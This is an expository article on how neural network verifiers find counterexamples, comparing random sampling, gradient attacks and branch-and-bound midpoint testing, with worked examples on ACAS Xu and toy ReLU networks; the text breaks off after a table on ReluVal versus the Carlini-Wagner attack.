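# Finding counterexamples by testing points in small input regions during neural network verification

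## Networks, properties and the two ways to look for a violation

Neural network verification means proving what a trained neural network can and cannot output. A user supplies a network, a range of allowed values for each input, and a rule for the outputs. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that every allowed input produces an output that obeys the rule. Most verifiers also look for a specific input that breaks the rule, because knowing only that the rule fails is of little use to an engineer who has to repair the network.

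A verifier can look for a violation in two ways. It can search the full set of allowed inputs directly, by drawing points at random or by moving a point step by step towards a bad output. It can also search during the proof, by cutting the set of inputs into pieces, discarding the pieces it can prove safe, and running the network on points inside the pieces that remain. Each point takes more computation in the second method, because the verifier has to do the proving first, but none falls in a piece already known to be safe.

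### Networks and properties

A feedforward neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds fixed offsets, and applies a simple function to each result. In most networks that verifiers handle, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer with weight matrix W and offsets b therefore turns its input v into ReLU(Wv + b). The last layer usually has no ReLU.

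Each ReLU unit, or neuron, is either on (it passes its number along) or off (it outputs zero). As long as no neuron switches, the network is a linear function of its inputs. A ReLU network is therefore made up of linear pieces, and its slope changes only where a neuron switches. With n neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, which is what makes verification difficult.

A property is a statement of the form "if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y", in the notation of the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020). X is the input region, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and Y is the set of allowed outputs. A counterexample is an x in X for which f(x) is outside Y.

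*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reduces a property to one number by adding a few layers to the end of the network, so that the new output is the margin by which the property holds. For the rule "the output is at most 20", the margin is 20 minus the output. If a property requires several conditions at once, its margin is the smallest of their margins; if any one condition is enough, it is the largest. A negative margin marks a counterexample, so the verifier must determine whether the lowest margin anywhere in the box is below zero. Running the network on a point in the box gives an upper bound on the lowest margin, but a proof needs a lower bound.

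### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers have tested many of these methods on the same set of networks, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the system originally used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers found that 45 small neural networks taking up less than 3 megabytes could replace it.

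Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each. Its five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which of the 45 networks is used.

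Property 3 is an example of a specification. Its box contains head-on encounters in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and both aircraft are fast. The property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. A counterexample would be five numbers describing an imminent collision for which the network's advisory is to carry on. Katz and colleagues proved that none exists in the 42 networks they checked.

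A counterexample can mean that the property is too strict rather than that the network is defective. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8, by contrast, confirmed a disagreement with the original lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

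In 2017, Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, needed about four and a half days of computing to prove property 1 on 41 networks, and ran out of time on the other four. The networks are still used as a benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 186 combinations of network and property in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

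### What a test can settle

A concrete test means running the network on one input and checking the output against the property. If the output violates the property, the property is false, because it must hold for every input in the box. If the output satisfies the property, the test shows only that the property holds for that input. Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Developers of an earlier version of the collision avoidance system had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues point out that even this cannot rule out faults between the tested points.

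Five inputs stored as 32-bit numbers allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, which is too many to test. A grid of tests would amount to a proof if one also knew a limit on how fast the output can change between neighbouring grid points, but that limit must hold over whole regions, so testing individual points cannot establish it.

Counterexamples also need checking, because computers round numbers. In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) found that some of the counterexamples from Reluplex were artefacts of rounding; for two of the ACAS Xu networks, the supposed violations of property 2 did not exist. The organisers of the 2026 competition therefore re-run every submitted counterexample in one fixed software environment. The input must lie inside the box, with no error allowed. If the output breaks the property only when the organisers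 allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count as evidence against a rival tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the details of the arithmetic can still determine whether an input very close to the edge of a property satisfies or violates it.

### Searching the whole region

Full-region testing looks for a counterexample in the original box, without dividing it. The simplest method is uniform random sampling, which draws a value for each input evenly from its range, runs the network, checks the output, and repeats. The samples are independent, so a graphics processor can run thousands at a time. The number of samples needed to find a counterexample depends on the violating share, which is the fraction of the box's volume that consists of counterexamples.

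Unlike random sampling, a gradient attack uses what is inside the network. The gradient of the margin gives the direction and rate at which the margin changes when each input moves slightly, and the procedure used to train networks can compute it quickly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step from x. It moves every input up or down by the same amount ε, according to the sign of the gradient, to reach x + ε · sign(∇J(x)), where J is a loss that rises as the output gets worse.

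A linear function with n inputs and weights of average size m shows most easily why a signed step beats random noise. The signed step pushes every term in the same direction, so the output changes by εmn. At a random point in the same box, the terms partly cancel. If all the weights are equally large, the typical change is only εm√(n/3), which is smaller by a factor of √(3n). That factor is about 4 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and about 48 for the 784 pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit. For a linear model, the signed step reaches the worst point in the box. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network, for which the step only approximates the worst point, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

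Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start from a random point in the box, take a small signed step, move the point back to the edge if it has left the box, and recompute the gradient. They repeat this until the cost stops rising, then start again from another random point. The restarts are necessary because the gradient describes only the flat piece the point is on, so the search can end at a local maximum below the highest cost in the box.

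Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the box, yet their loss values were nearly the same, with no outliers. This supports using PGD on networks of this kind, since almost any start does about as well as the best one. As they note, it does not rule out an isolated peak that no path reaches, and for a verifier an isolated violation counts as much as a broad one. Restarts can still help, as *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found when three random starts per image, rather than one, raised the attack's success rate on all four image collections.

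Many verifiers begin with a short search of this kind, and if it finds a violation, they don't need to attempt a proof. Among the 2026 entrants, NNV runs a fixed number of simulations before it attempts a proof, and SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline tool, runs PGD first.

### Bounds on a whole region

To prove that a property holds throughout a region, a verifier has to reason about all the region's points at once. The simplest way is interval arithmetic, which replaces each input with its range and then computes with ranges instead of single numbers. Multiplying a range by a weight scales both ends, and swaps them if the weight is negative. A ReLU raises any end below zero to zero. The result is a bound, which is a range guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on the region.

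Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network from their work on the verifier ReluVal. Its inputs are the distance x to an intruder, which lies in [4, 6], and the intruder's angle of approach y, which lies in [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y. The output, a steering angle, is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the property holds if the output never exceeds 20. Over this box the first neuron ranges over [11, 27] and the second over [5, 11]. Subtracting the ranges gives [11 − 11, 27 − 5], or [0, 22], so a violation seems possible.

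No input in the region produces an output of 22. That would require the first neuron to be 27, which happens only at x = 6 and y = 5, and the second to be 5, which happens only at x = 4 and y = 1. Interval arithmetic includes 22 because it does not account for both neurons depending on the same inputs.

One remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of ranges. Both neurons are positive throughout the box, so their ReLUs change nothing, and the output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y. Its range is [6, 16], which is exact and enough to decide the property. In larger networks, these symbolic bounds lose precision at every neuron that is on for some inputs in the region and off for others. At such a neuron, ReluVal replaces a lower formula that can turn negative with 0, and an upper formula of uncertain sign with its largest value. These constants no longer depend on the inputs. Even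 so, Wang and colleagues found that symbolic bounds reduced the error by about 86% on average compared with plain intervals. The strongest current verifiers use more refined versions of the same idea.

The other remedy is to cut the region. Here are the plain intervals again, with the range of y halved at 3:

| Region | 2x + 3y | x + y | Bound on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| y in [1, 5] | [11, 27] | [5, 11] | [0, 22] |
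| y in [1, 3] | [11, 21] | [5, 9] | [2, 16] |
| y in [3, 5] | [17, 27] | [7, 11] | [6, 20] |

Together the halves give [2, 20], which is still wider than the true range but enough to prove the property. The choice of which input to halve matters, because halving x at 5 would have given [1, 21], which does not prove the property.

Bounds tighten as regions shrink because each input has a narrower range from which to take contradictory values. Wang and colleagues quantify this using the fact that a ReLU network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most some constant L times the change in its input. The same holds for the widths of the ranges in interval arithmetic. If the region has width w and each input's range is cut into N equal parts, the combined bound is too wide by at most 2Lw/N. In the toy network, the plain bound is too wide by 12. Splitting both input ranges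 into halves reduces the excess to 6, and splitting them into quarters reduces it to 3.

Cutting each of five input ranges into ten parts makes 100,000 boxes. Cutting everywhere would take too much computation, so a verifier cuts only where the bounds are still inconclusive.

### The branch-and-bound loop

The procedure that does this is called branch and bound, after a 1960 method for optimization problems. The verifier keeps a list of regions, which at first contains only the full input region.

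1. Take a region from the list and compute bounds on the output over it.
2. If the bounds prove the property there, discard the region. It is a certified subregion and contains no counterexample.
3. Otherwise, run the network on one or more points inside the region. If one of them breaks the property, stop and report it.
4. If none does, split the region, put the parts on the list, and return to step 1.

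The search ends when the list is empty, which proves the property, or when it finds a counterexample. *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives the same two stopping conditions. In practice, the search may also run out of time and return "unknown".

Suppose the toy network must satisfy a stricter property, that its output is at most 13.5, and the verifier uses symbolic bounds and tests the midpoint of each region. The bound over the full box is [6, 16], which is too loose to prove the property, and the midpoint (5, 3) gives 11, which is allowed. The verifier then halves y. The lower half has the bound [6, 12], so the property holds there and the verifier discards it. The upper half has the bound [10, 16], and its midpoint gives 13, which is also allowed. Halving y again gives two quarters with bounds [10, 14] and [12, 16]. If the verifier takes the second quarter first, it finds a counterexample on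 its third test, because the midpoint (5, 4.5) gives 14.

Tools differ most in the choices they make at each step of the loop. A tool may test the midpoint, as ReluVal does by default. Some methods calculate bounds by solving a simplified version of the problem, and the worst point of that version is a natural candidate to test. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes how the verifier then runs the real network on the candidate and splits the problem if the violation is spurious, meaning that it exists only in the simplified version. Alternatively, a tool may run a separate search in each unresolved piece, as the procedure in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) does.

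The simplest way to split a box is to halve its longest side. ReluVal multiplies each input's width by the largest gradient the output can have with respect to it, and halves the input with the highest product. In the toy network the products are 2 for x and 8 for y, so this rule halves y, which is the cut that worked. Bunel and colleagues also tried quickly estimating the bounds for every possible cut and keeping the best one, which becomes slow when there are many inputs. For images, which have thousands of inputs, most tools instead split on whether a neuron is on or off.

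The order in which the verifier visits the regions can affect how soon it finds a counterexample when the property is false. If the property is true, the verifier has to certify every region, so the order doesn't change how many there are. In the toy run, taking the other quarter first would have taken one more test. Bunel and colleagues noted in 2020 that several verifiers, including ReluVal, simply went through the list of regions. By 2025, the order had become a research topic.

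Given enough time, midpoint tests will find any violation, provided the verifier eventually processes every region and keeps halving every side. If the margin is negative at some input, it is also negative at all nearby inputs, because the network is continuous. No valid bound can certify a region that contains such an input, so the boxes around it keep shrinking until a midpoint falls among the violating inputs. This can take a long time, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which in practice means that no known method is fast in every case.

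In the toy network, the loop is slower than following the gradient. At the midpoint of the full box, the output rises with both inputs, so increasing each input by half the box's width in that dimension leads to (6, 5), where the output is 16. This works because the network is linear over the whole box. If neurons switch on and off inside the box, the gradient at one point may lead away from the violation, whereas even a loose bound accounts for every linear piece of the network in the region.

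## How splitting changes the chance that a test hits a violation

Splitting a region spreads out the tests for a counterexample, because each piece gets its own. It also lets the verifier discard certified pieces and choose which of the others to visit first, but it takes time because the verifier must compute a bound for every piece. Spreading the tests out can at most halve the average number needed. Discarding and ordering pieces can save nearly all of the tests, but a bad order can make the search slower than random sampling.

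### Random tests on the whole region

If a share p of a region violates the property, a uniformly random test hits a violation with probability p. The chance that n independent tests all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The first hit takes 1/p tests on average. When p is 4%, the average is 25 tests, and a 95% chance of at least one hit requires 74.

Solving the formula for p gives an upper bound on the violating share when tests find no violation. After n such tests, one can be 95% confident that p is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n. Even a million tests without a violation are therefore consistent with a violating share of three in a million.

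Usually p is not known in advance. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, call it the violation rate and prove that computing it exactly is #P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the counting class #P. Their exact method also splits regions. It runs an ordinary verifier twice on each region, once to look for a violating input and once to look for an allowed one. If the region contains both, the method halves it. Otherwise all the inputs in the region are of one kind, and the method adds the region's volume to the total. On a toy network with two inputs, the violation rate is 87.7%, so most random tests would find a violation.

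### Spreading the tests

Suppose a tester cuts the region into k equal cells and runs one random test in each. If p₁, …, p_k are the violating shares of the cells, the chance that every test misses is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)⋯(1 − p_k). Because the cells are equal in size, the average of the p_i is p.

The geometric mean of non-negative numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean. Applied to the numbers 1 − p_i, this gives

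[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)⋯(1 − p_k)]^(1/k) ≤ [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + ⋯ + (1 − p_k)]/k = 1 − p.

Raising both sides to the power k shows that the chance of missing is at most (1 − p)^k, the chance that k tests drawn from the whole region all miss. The two are equal only if every cell has the same violating share. Spreading tests evenly over equal cells therefore never lowers the chance of hitting a violation and can raise it.

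Placing one random test in each cell improves the chance of hitting a violation modestly. For example, if the violations in the interval from 0 to 1 fill the stretch from 0.63 to 0.67, and the interval is split into 25 cells of width 0.04, the violations take up 25% of one cell and 75% of the next. The chance that at least one of the 25 tests hits a violation is then 1 − 0.75 × 0.25, or 81%, compared with 64% for 25 random tests over the whole interval. If the violations filled one cell exactly, testing every cell would be certain to find one.

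That is also the most favourable case for splitting in general. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, calculated that even then random testing is about 63% as effective (1 − 1/e, in the limit of many cells). The advantage appears only when the number of cells is of the same order as 1/p. With 50 cells and a violating share p of 0.001, random testing is already 98% as effective. Spreading tests across cells only stops them from landing in the same cell twice, and when violations are rare, the tests it moves to other cells would mostly miss anyway.

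### Results from software testing

Software testing researchers studied this question long before anyone verified neural networks. In partition testing, they divide a program's possible inputs into classes and test at least one input from each. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared this method with random testing and found little difference, although many had regarded random testing as the worst method available because it uses no knowledge of the program. In one of their cases, 32 random tests were as good as one test in each of 25 classes, so partitioning was worthwhile only if it took less effort than running seven extra tests.

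Hamlet and Taylor suspected that the simulation had been unfair to partition testing, so they varied its settings. Random testing was still at least 80% as effective in every variation. Making the classes more uniform, so that nearly all the inputs in a class failed or nearly all succeeded, changed little. Partition testing's advantage grew when they made the classes with high failure rates small, because random tests then seldom reached them. They concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when it puts more tests where failures are likely.

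Weyuker and Jeng (1991) gave the first mathematical analysis in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*. They found that partition testing can be better than random testing, equal to it or worse, depending on where the failures are. For example, suppose a region is split into two cells, one with 90% of the volume and the other with 10%, and 9% of the whole region violates the property. Two random tests on the whole region would find a violation 17% of the time. With one test in each cell, the chance is 90% if all the violations are in the small cell, because they fill nine tenths of it. If they are all in the large cell, the chance is only 10%, because the test in the small cell can't find any.

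Giving each cell a number of tests proportional to its volume avoids the bad case. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) collects proofs, dating from 1994 onward, that this allocation is never worse than random testing with the same number of tests. The argument is the same as for equal cells, but with weights. If cell i has a fraction w_i of the volume and gets n·w_i of the n tests, the chance of missing is the n-th power of a weighted geometric mean of the 1 − p_i, and that mean is at most 1 − p. The paper also reports a proof that no other allocation has this guarantee for every program.

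A safe allocation of tests may be only slightly better than random testing. In the two-cell example, if all the violations are in the large cell, nine tests there and one in the small cell have a 61.3% chance of hitting a violation, against 61.1% for ten random tests. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment on published programs with deliberately inserted errors, in which running one test in each of many equal cells improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average.

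Branch and bound breaks the proportional rule because a verifier typically runs one test in each piece it cannot certify, however small the piece is. The guarantee therefore does not cover it. Testing each piece once may still be right if small pieces are as likely to contain violations as large ones. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, treats the failure rates as uncertain instead of fixed and shows that partition testing with k classes can then be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a failure. In an extreme case, one of ten cells holds nearly all the volume, and each cell has an independent 1% chance of consisting entirely of violations and is otherwise safe. Ten random tests nearly all land in the large cell and find a violation about 1% of the time, compared with 9.6% for one test per cell.

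All of these results assume that the tester does not know where the failures are. Under that assumption, even a tester who knows the exact size and shape of the failing region can do no better than testing the points of a regular grid, in any order. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, summarise the proof that no plan can reduce the average number of tests by more than half compared with random testing. For the stretch from 0.63 to 0.67, a tester who does not know its position would need 13 tests on average with a 25-point grid, against 25 at random. A verifier can do better because its bounds provide information about where the failures are.

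### Discarding certified pieces

If violations fill a fraction p of a region's volume and the verifier certifies a fraction s of that volume, all the violations lie in the remaining 1 − s and fill a fraction p/(1 − s) of it. A random test in the remainder is therefore 1/(1 − s) times as likely to hit a violation as one in the whole region. Certifying half the region doubles the chance, and certifying 99% of it multiplies the chance by 100.

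If a share p of the region violates the property, discarding a certified share s lowers the average number of tests needed to hit a violation from 1/p to (1 − s)/p. This saves s/p tests, so whether the proof is worthwhile depends mainly on how rare violations are. If 4% of the region violates the property, certifying half of the region saves 12.5 tests, which may take less time than the proof. If only one millionth of the region violates it, the same proof saves half a million tests.

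In principle, the violating share of the remaining volume can approach 1. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) prove that the volumes their loop has shown to be safe and unsafe converge to the true values, so the undecided volume shrinks towards zero. The proof requires bounds that become exact as boxes shrink, a splitting rule that keeps returning to every input, a selection rule that eventually reaches every box, and a zero-volume boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. If a search discards only safe boxes, what remains will therefore eventually consist almost entirely of violations, provided the violations have some volume. The theorem does not limit how many boxes this takes.

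### A worked example

A network with one input and three hidden neurons is small enough to follow by hand. For x between 0 and 1, let

g(x) = ReLU(x − 0.6) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.65) + ReLU(x − 0.7).

The output g is zero up to x = 0.6, rises to 0.05 at 0.65, falls back to zero at 0.7 and stays there. The property is that g stays below 0.03. It fails exactly when x is between 0.63 and 0.67, so a random test hits a violation with probability p = 0.04, and random sampling needs 25 tests on average to find one.

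The verifier uses plain interval bounds, tests the midpoint of each piece it cannot certify, and always takes the left half first. On a piece from a to b, the upper bound on g is ReLU(b − 0.6) − 2 ReLU(a − 0.65) + ReLU(b − 0.7), because the positive terms are largest at the right end and the subtracted term is smallest at the left end.

| Piece | Upper bound on g | Midpoint test |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.7 | g(0.5) = 0 |
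| [0, 0.5] | 0 | none: certified |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.7 | g(0.75) = 0 |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.2 | g(0.625) = 0.025 |
| [0.5, 0.625] | 0.025 | none: certified |
| [0.625, 0.75] | 0.2 | g(0.6875) = 0.0125 |
| [0.625, 0.6875] | 0.0875 | g(0.65625) = 0.04375, a violation |

The fifth test finds a violation, after seven bound computations. By then the verifier has discarded 62.5% of the interval, which raises the violating share of the rest to 10.7%. Random testing there would take 9.4 attempts on average to find a violation. In the last piece, the violating share is 64%.

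Testing the same midpoints level by level, without computing any bounds, separates the effect of splitting from that of discarding. The order is 0.5, then 0.25 and 0.75, then the midpoints of the four quarters, and so on. In this order, the point 0.65625 is the 26th test, so splitting alone does no better than chance. If the search keeps this order but discards certified pieces, the same point becomes the eighth test, after ten bound computations. Discarding therefore accounts for the drop from 26 tests to 8, and going left first accounts for the drop from 8 to 5.

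Gradients help less here than they did in the toy steering network. The output is flat outside the range 0.6 to 0.7, so a gradient attack that starts elsewhere has no direction to move in. One random start in ten lands on a slope and reaches the violation in a few steps. The attack therefore needs ten starts on average, fewer than the 25 random tests, but it also has to compute a gradient at each start. It saves time only if running the network and computing the gradient together take less than about 2.5 times as long as running the network alone.

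### The order of the pieces

Suppose only one of k pieces contains violations, and a test in that piece is sure to find one. Testing the pieces in the best order then takes one test, a random order takes (k + 1)/2 on average, and the worst order takes k. The number of tests that ordering can save therefore grows with k, unlike the savings from spreading, which have a fixed limit.

Taking the left half first happens to suit this network. To the right of 0.7, all three neurons are on and their contributions cancel exactly, but plain interval arithmetic does not account for the cancellation and gives an upper bound of twice the width of the piece. The verifier cannot certify such a piece until it is narrower than 0.015. If it takes the right half first, it cuts everything from 0.75 to 1 into pieces 1/128 wide before it searches the region that contains the violation.

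| Search | Tests | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of the whole interval | 25 on average | 0 |
| Midpoints level by level, no discarding | 26 | 0 |
| Level by level, discarding | 8 | 10 |
| Left half first, discarding | 5 | 7 |
| Highest upper bound first, discarding | 13 | 25 |
| Right half first, discarding | 43 | 83 |

The obvious remedy is to visit the most suspicious piece first, meaning the one with the highest upper bound. Here that takes 13 tests, more than plain level-by-level order. The reason is that the bound on the harmless piece from 0.75 to 1 is 0.5, while the bound on the piece that contains the violation is only 0.2. A high bound can mean that a violation is near, or just that the bound is loose. (The verifier also has to bound both halves before it can choose between them, which adds to the count.)

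Better bounds make the order matter less. With symbolic bounds like ReluVal's, the three formulas cancel to the right of 0.7, and the verifier certifies the piece from 0.75 to 1 at once. Going right first then takes 7 tests and 11 bounds instead of 43 and 83. Better bounds can also improve the test points. For example, the verifier CORA computes its test points from the bounds instead of using midpoints.

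The best order depends on the aim. Boetius and colleagues take the most probable pieces first because certifying those removes the most undecided volume. This order suits measuring the violating share. A tool that needs only one counterexample may do better to start with a small piece that has a high concentration of violations, and verifiers for image classifiers use their own scores to pick a likely one.

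### The break-even cost of a bound

Suppose one bound takes as much compute as c tests. The left-first search then takes as much compute as 5 + 7c tests, and random sampling takes 25 tests on average, so splitting uses less compute only if c is below 20/7, or about 2.9. For the level-by-level search with discarding, c must be below 1.7. The right-first search with plain intervals uses more compute than random sampling for any value of c, because it runs 43 tests.

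The computation needed for real bounds can be above or below that limit. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), plain interval bounds take about as much computation as four runs of the network. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) gives the same figure and reduces it to about two by tracking the centre and half-width of each range instead of its two ends. The left-first search takes as much computation as 33 tests at four runs per bound, which is more than random sampling needs, but only 19 at two runs per bound, which is less.

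Tighter bounds take more computation. The 2022 paper estimates that methods that carry linear formulas through the network take on the order of d runs for a network with d inputs. This is practical for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but means hundreds of runs for a small image. The trade-off remains in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), where plain intervals are the fastest and loosest, and DeepPoly carries linear formulas back through the network in a single pass. α-CROWN adjusts those formulas by gradient descent, which takes longer but gives the tightest bounds of the three.

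The limit of 2.9 applies to a violation that is easy to hit. If the bump around 0.65 shrinks by a factor of 1,000, together with the threshold, random sampling needs 25,000 tests on average. The left-first search is barely affected. If a midpoint misses the violating stretch, the whole stretch lies in one half, so every miss halves the piece that contains it. At most 14 misses can occur before a midpoint must hit, so the search needs at most 15 tests and 29 bounds. A bound could therefore take more than 800 times as much computation as a test before random sampling caught up.

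*On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2014) compares random software testing with an ideal systematic method that divides a program's inputs into classes that entirely fail or entirely succeed, and tests each class once. A single test by either method covers its whole class. The paper calculates how long each systematic test can take before random testing becomes the faster way to cover a given fraction x of the inputs. This limit is at most 1/(e·x·(1 − x)) times the length of a random test. To cover 90% of the inputs faster than random testing, a systematic test must take less than about 4.1 times as long as a random one, and for 99%, less than about 38 times as long. If the classes are all the same size, the limits are lower, at about 2.6 and 4.65 times.

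*A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) shows that random tests find the easy cases quickly and then slow down, while systematic tests keep a steady pace. It therefore proposes starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones once the systematic tests are likely to find more per unit of time. In 24,000 simulations, this combination did about as well as the better of the two methods, or better. The general pattern also applies to verifiers, but the paper's figures do not carry over directly because they leave out methods that look for just one failing input. Verifiers that run a short attack before they attempt a proof follow the same logic, usually with a fixed budget instead of a calculated switching point.

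### More inputs

Violations become much harder to hit as the number of inputs grows. Let the region be a cube with side 1 in d dimensions, and let the violations fill a smaller cube with side 0.04. Their share of the volume is 0.04^d, so random sampling needs 25^d tests on average. A grid fine enough to be sure of hitting the small cube also needs about 25^d points. That is 625 tests for two inputs, 15,625 for three and 9,765,625 for five. Splitting without discarding any subregions doesn't prevent this growth, because it only spreads the tests more evenly. If the tester doesn't know where the violations are, even the best arrangement needs almost five million tests on average for five inputs.

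Discarding safe boxes can change this greatly. Suppose we extend the example to five inputs by applying g to each one and taking the smallest of the five results. The property is again that this result stays below 0.03, and it fails only if all five inputs are between 0.63 and 0.67. Suppose also that the verifier bounds the smallest result by the smallest of the five upper bounds. A box is then safe if any one of its sides is safe, so a single proof about one input removes a whole slab of the cube. If the verifier halves the inputs in turn and takes the left half first, it finds a violation after 21 tests and 31 bounds. A gradient attack can't rule out regions this way. It needs a starting point with all five inputs between 0.6 and 0.7, which takes 100,000 random starts on average.

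Most of that success comes from the favourable order. If the verifier instead works level by level until it has halved every input four times, plain intervals leave 6 of the 16 stretches undecided along each input, so 7,776 of the 1,048,576 boxes remain undecided. Random testing in those boxes would take about 72,000 attempts on average to find a violation. That is far fewer than 9.8 million, but the count still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

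The bounds can also fail to help. In this example, a box is safe if one input is safe, but in a network that mixes its inputs, looseness from one input can make the bound useless for all of them. If the verifier could certify nothing until every side of a box was 1/128 wide, there would be about 34 billion boxes, roughly 3,500 times the number of tests that random sampling needs.

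## ReluVal: testing the midpoint of each subregion of an aircraft controller's inputs

ReluVal, which Wang and colleagues released in 2018, runs the branch-and-bound loop on the ACAS Xu networks and tests the midpoint of every box it cannot certify. In their experiments, it found a counterexample in all 40 cases where one existed, while a well-known gradient attack found at most 24. This is early evidence that testing inside subregions works better than searching the whole region, but the evidence is weaker than it looks.

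### How ReluVal searches

ReluVal's symbolic bounds are a lower and an upper linear formula for each neuron. To compute a neuron's upper formula, ReluVal multiplies positive weights by the previous layer's upper formulas and negative weights by its lower ones. The lower formula uses the opposite pairing. The search then follows the usual loop, testing one point in each undecided box, and stops after a preset number of rounds.

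Rounding errors could make ReluVal discard a box that contains a violation. To prevent this, ReluVal rounds the lower end of every range down and the upper end up, so a range computed with 32-bit numbers still contains every possible output.

ReluVal uses each input's smear value to choose which one to halve. The smear value is the input's width multiplied by a bound on the gradient with respect to that input. To bound the gradients over a box, ReluVal assigns each ReLU a slope of 1 if it is on throughout the box, 0 if it is off throughout, and the range [0, 1] if it is undecided. It then multiplies these slopes backwards through the weights to get a range for the gradient with respect to each input.

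The gradient bound can be loose for the same reason that output bounds are. In the one-input network of the previous section, all three neurons are undecided on the piece from 0.5 to 0.75. The gradient range is therefore [0, 1] − 2 · [0, 1] + [0, 1], or [−2, 2], although the network's slope always stays between −1 and 1.

ReluVal also uses these gradient ranges to avoid some splits. If the gradient with respect to an input is positive throughout the box, or negative throughout, the output takes its largest and smallest values at the ends of that input's range. ReluVal then replaces the range with its two end values and never has to split it. In the toy steering network, whose output is x + 2y, both gradients are always positive, so the box reduces to its four corners. The corner (6, 5) gives 16, which immediately violates the stricter limit of 13.5, whereas midpoint tests needed three attempts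 even in a favourable order.

This argument works for a limit on a single output. Most ACAS Xu properties compare scores, and two scores that both rise with an input can cross and then cross back, so a violation can occur in the middle of the input's range without occurring at either end. For those properties, the difference between the scores has to be monotonic.

Wang and colleagues measured how much each part of ReluVal contributes. Symbolic formulas cut the running time by 99.99% compared with plain intervals. Using smear values to choose which input to split, instead of taking the inputs in turn, saved up to 96%, and the monotonicity shortcut saved 17% on average. The smear rule reduced the average depth of splitting by only 11%, but each extra level can double the number of boxes, so removing four or five levels is enough to explain a 25-fold (96%) saving.

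ReluVal distributes boxes over parallel threads and moves work from busy threads to idle ones, because some parts of the input region need much deeper splitting than others. Working on several parts at once gives some protection against checking boxes in a bad order, but nothing directs the search towards a violation.

### The comparison with a gradient attack

Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which was designed to find the smallest change to an image that alters its classification. The attack starts from a given input and follows the gradient of a specially constructed loss. Because its result depends on where it starts, they ran it from between 10 and 50 random starting points for each of 40 violated ACAS Xu properties. ReluVal, which needs no starting point, found a counterexample for all 40.

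| Random starts | Found by the attack, out of 40 | Missed | Expected if every start had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 85% | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 75% | 11.1 |
| 30 | 17 | 57.5% | 15.4 |
| 40 | 21 | 47.5% | 19.1 |
| 50 | 24 | 40% | 22.3 |

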